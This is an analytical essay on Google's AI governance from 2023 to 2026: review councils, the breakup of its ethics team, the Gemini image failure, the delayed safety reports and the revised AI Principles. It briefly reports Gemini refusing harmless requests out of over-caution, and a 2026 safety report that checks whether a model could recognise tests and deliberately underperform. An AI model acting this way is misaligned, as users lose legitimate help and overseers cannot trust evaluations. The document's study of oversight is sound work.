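This made responsibility harder to trace than it had been with Bard, where it was clear that Gennai had changed the evaluation and senior leaders had approved the launch. The Gemini model had passed the laboratory's review, but the laboratory had not reviewed the finished product, so product executives and the laboratory could each point to a fact in their own defense.

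### How independent was the council?

Ibrahim and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, were the RSC's two chairs in early 2026, before Google moved the laboratory's AI responsibility team to global affairs that September. Google DeepMind did not name the chairs in its 2023 letter, so King may not have been one when the council reviewed the first Gemini models.

Ibrahim's two roles could conflict. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, about seven and a half years after she joined, she said she oversaw the operations that brought the laboratory's research and products to market, as well as all its work on responsibility and frontier safety. If a safety concern threatened a launch date, she was responsible for both. King's job was closer to that of a dedicated reviewer, but if Ibrahim oversaw all the responsibility work,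 King presumably reported to her, even though they chaired the council together.

The rest of the council had similar ties, since its members were leaders of the laboratory whose models they reviewed. The team that prepared the assessments worked there too. The evidence was more independent than the council, because the assurance testers were not part of the development team and some testers came from outside Google. The council could learn from the test results that a model had a problem, but it did not have to recommend a delay.

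A council of insiders has advantages. Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that all the laboratory's models go to the council, as do research areas "even as they're getting identified". Reviewers who join a project this early can change its direction easily, whereas Bard's reviewers submitted their evaluation after Pichai had announced the product. Researchers may also be franker with colleagues than with an outside inspector. These are good reasons to involve insiders from the start, but not to have the same people give the final advice on a release. Google DeepMind could have kept the early discussions and added a few members with no stake in the launch.

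No public document records the RSC, or the committee before it, refusing or delaying a release. The closest case is the wait for Gemini Ultra, which Google presented as a period for early experimentation and feedback and did not attribute to the council. Google DeepMind did credit the RSC with helping to prompt SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated images.

The best-documented review, of the protein-structure system AlphaFold, ended in a wider release. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts, many of whom argued strongly for free and widespread access. It had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded it to publish them with clear labels. The committee endorsed the plan, and as of September 2022 Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse or harm. The review was careful, but DeepMind was giving away a scientific tool and did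 not have to weigh safety against catching up with ChatGPT.

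## The breakup of the Responsible Innovation team, 2023 to 2024

The number of AI Principles reviews more than doubled in 2023, and in January 2024 Google broke up the team that ran them. Google said the change would strengthen the work, but its employees weren't sure who would do the reviews.

### What Google counted as a review

Google reported more than 500 AI Principles reviews in 2023, or about ten a week. It had begun to review every generative AI project, and it announced more than 25 AI products and features at its May conference alone.

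The Responsible Innovation team had about 30 people, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. If all of them had worked only on reviews for 220 working days, each review would have received about 13 days of one person's time. The actual figure must have been lower, because the team also ran training and fairness tests. If the team was the same size in 2022, the time available for each review had more than halved since then.

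The 2023 total is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In 2022 Google wrote that its reviewers could draw on lessons from "thousands" of AI Principles reviews since 2019. "Thousands" means at least 2,000. Google did only about 250 reviews in 2022, so even if the count ran through the end of that year, at least 1,750 must have come from the previous three years. That is an average of more than 580 a year, which is higher than the 2023 total. The early pace was much slower, with just over 100 reviews in the first six months, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*.

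| Period | Google's figure | Reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | About 4 |
| 2019 to 2022 | "Thousands" | About 10 or more |
| 2022 | Less than half the 2023 total | About 5 or fewer |
| 2023 | More than 500 | About 10 |

The "thousands" probably included work outside the central team. In its report for 2022, Google credited that team with only "hundreds" of reviews that year. Google Cloud, the health group and the hardware group had their own reviewers, and research papers went through separate checks. Google also described product-specific reviews that gathered information for a later central review, so it may have counted some products twice.

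Google never defined what counted as a review in these totals. A quick look at an email-drafting button and a two-month study of a medical chatbot could each count as one. The 2023 figure is therefore good evidence that the reviewers were busy, but it does little to show that Google was examining its products more thoroughly.

### Ethics as a business risk

Google was already changing the process to cope with the volume. In its 2023 report, Google wrote that it was increasingly integrating AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system a large company uses to track serious risks such as fraud or lawsuits. The Responsible Innovation team had borrowed methods from this system in 2022.

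The risk system would support "first-line reviews" of AI issues. Google didn't define the term, but in risk management the first line is usually the people who run a business, and specialists form a second line that checks their work. Product teams would presumably look for problems in their own products first, as proposed in Google's "Green Lane" slides early in 2023. A common pre-launch process would also compare early designs with existing and expected laws, industry standards and the AI Principles. A team that found a problem might add a safety filter or keep refining the model. For familiar risks, such as false statements by a chatbot, Google gave teams self-service guides with common remedies.

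This approach has advantages for ethics reviewers. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight unnamed technology companies. Where the ethics review had become a standard step before release, product teams expected it and had to think about harms in advance. One interviewee described the earlier stage, when reviews were optional, as "banging on virtual doors". Formal procedures also gave reviewers more power in negotiations, and some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Most consumer product teams at Google had been free to skip a review, so a compulsory step could close the largest gap in the system.

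But Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff got results mainly when they could present a concern as a legal risk or a product flaw. Companies rarely prioritized other concerns. Having a formal procedure also did not settle who made the final decision. One company with well-defined release procedures brought in an applied scientist three months before a major launch and told them, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

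A standard process might not have produced some of Google's refusals, such as the executive council's 2020 decision to hold back new services that read emotions from faces. A product team that checked its design against a list of legal requirements might have found nothing wrong. The list also included the AI Principles, but they are vague, and a team interpreting them for its own product will tend to choose the reading that lets it launch.

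Universal Dubbing, a service that translates a video and alters the speaker's lips to match, shows what a specialist could add to a review. The same technology can make convincing deepfakes, but research with the University of Arizona had found that realistic dubbed videos helped people learn a language faster. AI Principles reviewers approved the project for research and education, under strict access controls. A checklist could have told the team to add a watermark, but someone had to weigh the value to students against the danger of deepfakes to limit the service to the uses with the clearest benefit. Google later began to expand the service to authorised partners and didn't say whether the same reviewers had agreed.

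Google had also become more willing to generate realistic pictures of people, which it had blocked in its image generator Imagen in 2022. In 2023 it weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and chose to make the technology available with testing and filters. This may have been the right decision. But an assessment by someone outside the product team is especially useful when a company's commercial interest and its account of the public benefit favor the same choice, as they did here.

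### January 2024: most reviewers go to Trust and Safety

Jen Gennai left her post as head of the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left for Salesforce the same month. Google moved about 90% of the 30-person team to Trust and Safety and kept the rest in the compliance office. BTW Media reported no layoffs.

Gennai did not respond to requests for comment, and her reasons for leaving are not public. No published evidence connects her departure to the dispute over Bard, which had been in the news nine months earlier. She later became head of risk and responsible AI at the firm T3, according to her speaker profile.

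BTW Media presented the split as a result of Gennai leaving, but Google had probably decided on the general direction before then. In its 2023 report, which refers to 2024 as the future, Google wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations "across different functions". The wording gave little indication that this could mean dividing up the central team, which the company had moved into the compliance office only about a year before to centralise governance.

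Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the change would bring responsible AI work into the company's well-established trust and safety operation, and strengthen and expand that work across Google. He declined to explain how the company would handle the work in future. Employees were unsure what would happen to AI Principles reviews, as Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* also reported.

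Their uncertainty was reasonable. Three people could not carry out ten reviews a week, so the work had to move to Trust and Safety with the other 27 people, pass to the product teams, or be cut back. Google also didn't say which of the two groups, if either, could now refuse to approve a project.

The executive at the top probably stayed the same. BTW Media placed the compliance office in global affairs, the organisation under Kent Walker, and Digital Watch placed Trust and Safety there too. If both are right, the reviewers changed colleagues and perhaps duties, but still worked under the man who had told Google's executive council to "get in line" after ChatGPT appeared. (In 2026 Google would send DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs as well.)

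Trust and Safety was under strain when the reviewers arrived. By early March, Google was cutting fewer than 10 of about 250 jobs in one of the division's groups, according to The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024). Meanwhile, a manager was asking for volunteers to stand by at weekends and test answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which had embarrassed the company in February. One person described the division's workload as overwhelming. For a year, members of the division and others working on AI safety had struggled with low morale and felt they had little power. Google said that it had planned the cuts long before, as part of wider cost-cutting, and that the reorganisation would give its AI products more support and eventually let it add trust and safety roles.

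Emergency testing of a chatbot that is already public can take reviewers' time away from slower work, such as testing a product due out in the summer. But Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams often won support by responding well to a crisis, so the reviewers might have gained some standing from the emergency work.

### April 2024: the researchers go to DeepMind

The second move involved different people. *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) described Marian Croak's Responsible AI team as a technical research group and Gennai's team as an operations and governance group, with more than 200 people between them.

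In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also confirmed that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He wrote that the moves created "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". Google was also standardising launch requirements for AI features.

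Pichai had a good practical reason for the move. In the same note he transferred the remaining model-building teams from Google Research to DeepMind. If the Responsible AI researchers had stayed in Google Research, they would have been studying the safety of large models in a division that no longer built them. Researchers who work near the developers can test a model early and suggest changes to its training, which may fix a problem more thoroughly than filtering the finished product. Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics teams inside engineering groups knew more about upcoming products and could plan their work better.

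The researchers lost some independence because they now belonged to the laboratory whose models they might need to criticise, and its leaders were under pressure to catch up with OpenAI. Pichai said the whole reorganisation would simplify decisions and help Google "work better and faster". He gave the researchers no new power over launches and did not explain how they would work with the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council, which already reviewed its models.

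The note ended with a warning about dissent. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported that Google had just fired 28 employees after a sit-in against its ties to Israel. Pichai wrote that open discussion was worth preserving, but that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". In 2018, before Google had any AI Principles reviewers, employee protests had pushed it out of Project Maven. By 2024 protesting was riskier, and the official reviewers had just lost their central team.

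### Stronger, or without an owner?

Google's case for the breakup rests on scale. Thirty specialists could not keep up with a company that was adding generative AI to most of its products, and if the number of reviews had doubled again, they would have faced about 20 a week. Trust and Safety had far more people, long experience of how products go wrong, and a role in setting rules for the whole company. Digital Watch noted that most teams had never been required to consult the Responsible Innovation team, so the breakup did not remove a check that every product had to pass. Setting a modest requirement for every launch may protect more people than offering an excellent review that product managers can skip.

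The employees worried that, with the work split among several groups, each could be accountable for its part while no one was accountable for whether a product should launch at all. The old team had a head and a remit that covered all of Google's core services, so product managers with questions and engineers with concerns knew whom to contact. By May 2024, DeepMind's researchers were studying the models, Trust and Safety was testing products, a few people remained in compliance, and some product areas ran their own reviews.

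Trust and Safety also has a different focus, mostly abuse, such as a fraudster using a product to deceive people. The credit-scoring system that Google Cloud turned down in 2020 could have harmed borrowers even if an honest bank had used it as intended. Staff trained to look for bad actors might not notice that kind of harm. But the 27 reviewers took their expertise with them, and Gennai had come from Trust and Safety, so the division was not new to questions of fairness.

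The reviewers probably lost little formal power in the breakup, because they had little left. During the Bard dispute, their own manager had removed their recommendation, and senior executives had approved the launch. The more serious risk was that Google would no longer have a known place where a specialist could record an objection.

Google's argument is convincing on testing, because a larger division can do more of it, but much weaker on decisions. Google could have answered the employees' main concern by naming the person or team now responsible for AI Principles reviews, but its spokesperson declined to do so.

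### The reviews after the breakup

The next evidence came in May 2024, when Google published *End-to-end responsibility* (2024). For five years the company had published an annual report on its progress with the AI Principles. The new paper instead described an "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" with four phases: research, design, govern and share. Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of Trust and Safety, signed the foreword.

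Some form of review had survived. Google wrote that reviewers assessed risks in both a model and the product that used it, and understood that these risks could differ. The taxonomy of harms that the old team had used still informed assessments before launch. Google had also built a new team to look for unexpected failures in generative AI products by trying to provoke them. It had hired an outside firm, Coalfire, to assess how ready Google Cloud's AI risk management was for two new industry standards.

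The paper repeated Pichai's claim about clearer accountability almost word for word, but it didn't identify the team that ran AI Principles reviews or give the number of reviews for the year so far. Richardson also introduced Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Its governance chapter named no central ethics team, but described launch requirements and "leadership reviews", in which executives examined the test results and made the launch decision. A year later Google described "multilayered" oversight of the whole life of an AI system, according to Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development*.

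The missing count doesn't prove that Google reviewed fewer products after the breakup, because when an ethics check is part of a standard launch process, there may be no separate review to count. But the old totals, though vague, showed outsiders that the number of reviews had doubled in 2023. Outsiders had no comparable figure to test Google's claim that the work had grown stronger in 2024.

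## The Gemini image failure of 2024 and the late Gemini safety report of 2025

Google published no review totals for the period after the breakup, so two troubled releases are better evidence of how the reorganised system worked. In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and the company had to switch the feature off. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, but did not publish a safety report on it for 22 days.

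### False pictures of Vikings and popes

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its chatbot. *Google CEO Addresses Gemini AI Controversy, Vows Changes* (McKay) reported that users who asked for Vikings, Nazis or popes got pictures of women and people from ethnic minorities. *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* (Value the Markets) reported that some users accused the tool of anti-white bias. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) listed Elon Musk among the critics who called Google "woke". On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

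The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems, such as violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, he wrote, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

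There was a real problem to correct, because image generators learn from large collections of pictures and tend to repeat the imbalances in them. Google had already found such biases in Imagen, and Gemini's image feature ran on its successor, Imagen 2.

Raghavan said that two things had gone wrong with the correction:

- Google had not allowed for requests that should clearly *not* produce a range of people. Gemini therefore varied the ethnicity of a medieval pope just as it would vary that of a footballer.
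- Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended. It treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

Value the Markets fairly called this a "partial explanation". Raghavan did not disclose whether Google had retrained a model or used software that altered users' requests before they reached Imagen 2. The difference affects how hard the fault was to fix, since engineers can delete an added instruction in minutes but need longer to retrain a model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It returned after about six months, first for paying customers.

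The explanation also covers only the pictures. McKay reported that Gemini had equated Musk's influence on society with Hitler's, and a rule about showing a range of people can't have caused that.

### What the tests missed

Ordinary users found the fault within three weeks by typing simple requests, so either Google's testers tried few historical requests or nobody acted on their findings. McKay asked why Google's red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and other testing had missed it. SiliconANGLE noted that Google had announced a red team in July 2023.

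One likely reason is that the testers were looking for the opposite mistake, too little variety, which everyone who worked on image generators knew about. Suppose a tester asks for a hundred pictures and counts how many kinds of people appear. Varied pictures of popes would pass this test just as varied pictures of footballers would. To catch the fault, the tester would also need requests with a narrow right answer, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", which Raghavan gave as an example of something Gemini should have drawn accurately. Adding a few dozen of these would have taken little work.

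The refusals were perhaps harder to catch. Raghavan wrote that the model became over-cautious "over time". If some of this happened after the final tests, even a thorough review before launch would have missed it, and someone would have had to keep testing the live product to find it.

### Authority, testing or judgement?

Google has not named the people who reviewed the image feature. If it divided the work as it had for the first Gemini models, the fault probably lay mainly with the product reviewers rather than Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Raghavan said Google did the tuning when it built the feature in Gemini. Testing the chatbot or the image generator alone would not have shown the whole problem.

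Google had broken up its central team of product reviewers in January 2024, just before the launch. The review had probably begun before then, which weakens the case for blaming the breakup. It may still have distracted the reviewers, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Unlike with Bard, no published account describes a reviewer who wanted to block the image feature and was overruled. Journalists uncovered the dispute over Bard within weeks, so a similar dispute over this much bigger embarrassment would probably have come out too. Google also easily stopped the feature once its executives wanted to. This therefore looks like mainly a failure of testing and secondly one of judgement, because somebody chose to apply one default to every request and somebody accepted the test results as good enough for a launch.

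A stronger veto would not have helped unless a reviewer knew about the fault. Bard's reviewers knew what was wrong but could not stop the launch. The reviewers of the image feature may have had the power to stop its launch but no reason to do so. Authority can still lead to more testing, because a reviewer who can delay a launch can insist on another week of tests without the product team's agreement, which a reviewer who can only advise would need.

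Google chose to promote variety in Gemini's images, but the rest of the evidence suggests that the failure came from carelessness. Some critics saw a more basic error of judgement and accused Google of imposing its politics on users. Fortune (2024) described Gemini as "openly exhibiting favoritism" toward ethnic minorities. However, a company that wanted to rewrite history for political reasons would probably not have started by showing people from ethnic minorities in Nazi uniforms.

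### What Pichai promised

Sundar Pichai wrote to staff a few days after the pause. His memo, published in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, promised to review what had happened and "make sure we fix it at scale". Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on the same memo, in which Pichai listed the actions that would follow:

- structural changes
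- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
- robust evaluations and red-teaming
- technical recommendations

Most of the list concerned finding faults earlier, an appropriate response to a failure of testing. But Google already had a red team and already ran evaluations before launches, so Pichai was promising to improve existing practices. He didn't say who would have to approve the next launch or whether that person could refuse. Google has not published the results of its review.

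The April 2024 reorganisation seems to have delivered some of the promised changes, though parts of it might have happened without the scandal. The standard launch requirements for AI features are the best argument for those changes, because they can apply even when a product team sees no problem with its own work.

In the memo, Pichai called Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable", whereas he had described Bard's false answers as expected. Yet bad advice about scuba diving can kill someone, while the pictures mainly offended and misled people. Google may have reacted more strongly to the pictures because that fault was easier to fix, or because a screenshot of a false pope usually spreads faster than a dangerous answer about diving. If publicity was the main reason, the strength of Google's response was a poor guide to which faults were most harmful.

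### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

A year later, a dispute arose over disclosure because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, even though its reviewers had often required teams to publish one.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
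| 16 April | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers to the card |
| 9 May | Google publishes a new version of the card and renames the March model in it |
| 29 August | UK parliamentarians publish an open letter to Hassabis |

Criticism began in the week of the release. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". It contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published safety reports with their models, though Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before the accompanying safety document.

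Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, through both the developers' own evaluations and the separate assurance evaluations. If so, the RSC could have seen safety results before the launch, and only the public had to wait for them. If Google had also written an internal model card, as it did for the first Gemini models, it had much of the material for a public one on 25 March and did not require publication before release.

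Google DeepMind's first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. In it, the laboratory called the model Google's most advanced for complex tasks, but said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card did not mention any testing by outsiders. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

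The delay mattered because many people want these reports for what they reveal about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Readers of the first card could learn something about how the model behaved in ordinary use, but could not check Google's conclusion that such capabilities did not make it unsafe to release.

### "Experimental" again

Google explained that the March release was experimental, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. A similar label had limited the review of Bard in 2023, and this time the label delayed a public document.

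A reasonable version of Google's argument is that a laboratory may change a model several times before the final release, and a long report on a version that lasts six weeks would waste the testers' time. Early users also find faults that help the company write a better report.

But Google released the model to paying subscribers first and to people with free accounts within days. The risk to the public depends on what a model can do and who can use it, not on whether it is labeled "experimental". Google also used its labels inconsistently. In the April card, it called the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". When Google DeepMind updated the card in May, it renamed that version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for a newer one.

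Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the laboratory's public list of these documents, has no card for the older Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". If an experimental model doesn't need a card until it leaves the experimental stage, a model that stays experimental never needs one.

### The letter from parliamentarians

In an open letter published by PauseAI, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August 2025 of violating international pledges on AI safety. TIME reported that the signatories included digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI's web page for the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), later listed 63 signatories. On that page, Browne warned of a "dangerous race" if companies like Google treated their commitments as optional.

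*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. They also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of the outside testers. The first request was the shrewdest because it would have made the experimental label irrelevant.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Kahn and Nolan reported that in April it had already called the accusation of a broken promise "inaccurate". Whether Google broke a promise depends on which of its commitments is considered.

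In the White House commitments of 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", as quoted by Fortune. The scope covered models more powerful than those already available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a public release and, by many accounts, the best model in the world, so the commitment appears to have covered it. However, the companies did not promise to publish on the day of release, so Google could say that its report was late by its rivals' standards but did not break the commitment.

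Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Commitment I was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the words "as appropriate" let Google decide how much outside testing was enough. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

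In Commitment VIII of the same agreement, the signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. A company that involved no outsiders still had to say so. Google's first card did not mention outside testers. The update of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them or saying whether any government was involved, and PauseAI reports that Google did not answer that question when journalists asked.

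The third charge is the strongest because it does not depend on whether 22 days is too long or on what counts as an experiment. Google's best defence is that mentioning unnamed testers was a kind of explanation, and that the commitment did not explicitly require names. That might be enough for private firms, but the mention left out governments, which the commitment named first.

Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after the release on 25 March. The institute's tests could still have led Google to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but they came too late to inform the decision to launch it. Google's commitments did not clearly require earlier access.

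None of the signatories could compel Google to act. As PauseAI acknowledges in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the commitments were voluntary. Google made the promise and kept the power to interpret it, much as it had with its AI Principles.

### Were later reports on time?

Google published a safety document on the same day as most of its major releases after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table counts the first model card or safety report, even if a fuller one came later.

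| Model | Release | First safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon, selected partners | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
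| Gemini 4 Argon, everyone | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, selected partners | 28 October 2026 | None listed by 5 November | At least 8 days |

Most of the model card dates come from Google's list, which gives the date each card was published or last updated. An updated card can therefore appear later than it first came out, but not earlier. For example, the list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the first card came out in April. So if a card's listed date matches the model's release date, the card was not late.

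The documents also grew. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more information than in previous cards. That month it also published a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, in which it admitted that its estimates of harm from weapons of mass destruction were "highly uncertain". It still did not name its outside testers, an omission criticized in the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

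Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the first Gemini 4 model, ran to more than 90 pages, about 15 times the length of the first 2.5 Pro card. It covers outside testing of Argon's potential to help with weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also considers whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly. According to the report, Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed it up from end to end. The report's length does not prove its quality, but it covers the subjects that Google had postponed in April 2025.

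The reason Google improved is less clear. The parliamentarians' letter can't fully explain it, because Google had published the same-day card for Deep Think four weeks earlier. The criticism in March and April may have helped. Since January 2026, a Californian law has also required large developers to publish a report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model, so Google's most recent on-time reports are weak evidence that it takes voluntary promises more seriously. Commercial pressure had not eased. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported in 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while competitors released powerful models. If Google could publish on time under that pressure, it could probably have done so in March 2025.

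Gemini 4 brought back a gap, this time between a limited release and a wider one. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google first gave both Argon and its successor, Carbon, to approved cybersecurity partners in what Google calls the Fairwind Program. This was much closer to a real experiment than the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the users were few and vetted, and Google said that it would use their feedback to improve Carbon's guardrails before a wider release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that release on 10 November.

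Argon and Carbon each spent 13 days in the limited stage. This may be a coincidence, but it looks more like a planned schedule than a wait until the guardrails met some standard. Google did not say which findings by the partners would have stopped either launch. It could have made the limited stage more useful to outsiders by publishing Argon's safety report at its start on 30 September. Independent experts would then have had almost two weeks to raise objections before everyone could use the model. When the report comes out on the day of general release, they can object only after Google has made its decision.

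## The 2025 AI Principles and the new launch reviews

On 4 February 2025, a year after it broke up the Responsible Innovation team, Google rewrote the AI Principles that the team had applied. It dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In reports published in 2025 and 2026, Google described a new launch process. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The old principles would have given a reviewer better grounds to object to that agreement.

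### The 2018 and 2025 texts compared

Google's *AI Principles* now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares each clause of the 2018 text with its replacement.

| 2018 | 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed where benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Benefits should "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks | Google kept the test but dropped a promise to respect local cultural, social and legal norms |
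| Avoid unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race or income | "Avoid unfair bias" | No list of characteristics |
| Build and test for safety, with monitoring "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" testing, monitoring and safeguards | Firmer on monitoring |
| Give people chances for feedback, explanations and appeal | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback | No explanations or appeal |
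| Offer notice, consent and control over data | Promote privacy and security | Less specific; intellectual property added |
| Uphold scientific excellence | Scientific method, "rapid iteration" and open inquiry | Speed added |
| Limit harmful uses, judged by four factors | No equivalent | Removed |
| No technology likely to cause overall harm | Only the benefit-and-risk test | Exclusion removed |
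| No weapons | No equivalent | Removed |
| No surveillance that violates international norms | No equivalent | Removed |
| No technology whose purpose contravenes international law or human rights | Oversight to "align with" international law and human rights | A refusal became an aim |

Google kept the benefit-and-risk test almost word for word but moved it under "bold innovation", where the other items are about advancing research and solving problems.

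Google kept part of the four factors outside the Principles. It wrote in the post announcing the change that it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available, general-purpose technology. This distinction probably mattered more to Google's military work in 2026 than anything in the Principles.

### Google's reasons and the objections

Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that companies could now draw on common standards from bodies such as the G7. It also cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI. It said that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

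The national security argument explains the removal of the weapons clause better than the spread of AI does. Anyone who thinks democratic countries need advanced AI to defend themselves will see a flat refusal to work on weapons as a drawback, perhaps a major one. The spread of AI is a fair reason to rewrite rules drafted for narrower products, but it doesn't explain why the clause was removed, because a company can sell a general-purpose tool and still forbid particular uses, as Google does in its terms of use.

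EPIC, a US privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise to limit military use of its products. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google posted the new text weeks after Sundar Pichai attended President Donald Trump's inauguration. But Google was interested in defence work before then, and had held a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract since December 2022, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

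Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, was willing to grant the national security argument, but he argued in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Google could still choose which military uses to support. For example, it could help with missile defence but not with weapons that choose their own human targets.

### What a reviewer can no longer cite

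Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Both versions contain this test, but the 2018 text also had exclusions for weapons and surveillance that applied regardless of the benefits, and Hassabis had helped to announce their removal. Turner argued that a principle has to be a commitment made beforehand, so that it still holds when the benefits of breaking it look large.

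Suppose a customer asks Google to build software that picks bombing targets from drone video. In 2018 a reviewer could have cited the weapons clause and argued that the software's main purpose was to directly facilitate injury. If the people deciding the case agreed, the value of the contract would not have mattered. Under the 2025 text, the reviewer has to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the risks. The sales team can reply that better targeting spares bystanders and helps defend a democracy. Both claims may be true, and an ethics specialist has no good way to measure either.

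A reviewer can still cite human rights under the 2025 principles. The four tests that Google and BSR settled on for surveillance tools in 2022 came from human rights law, so they could still apply after Google dropped the surveillance clause. But the old principles barred any project whose purpose contravened human rights, while Google now promises only "appropriate" oversight to align its work with human rights. A project team can therefore answer a human rights objection by adding some oversight.

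The old exclusions had gaps too. A chatbot's principal purpose is not to injure people, so a reviewer might have lost an argument against selling Gemini to the military even under the 2018 text. Still, according to Turner, that text led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

### From policy to monitoring

Google laid out its current process in Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February. In outline:

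1. Researchers identify risks, and Google writes policies on what its models and products may produce, in areas such as child safety and medical information.
2. Testers check models and products against these policies. One group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Another tests new kinds of system, such as agents that carry out tasks for a user.
3. Developers reduce the risks by training the model further or putting filters around it. Google also phases launches across languages and regions, and adds protections for users under 18.
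4. Experts review the launch, guided by the AI Principles, and judge whether the safeguards are adequate.
5. After the launch, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse and new faults, partly by examining usage logs.

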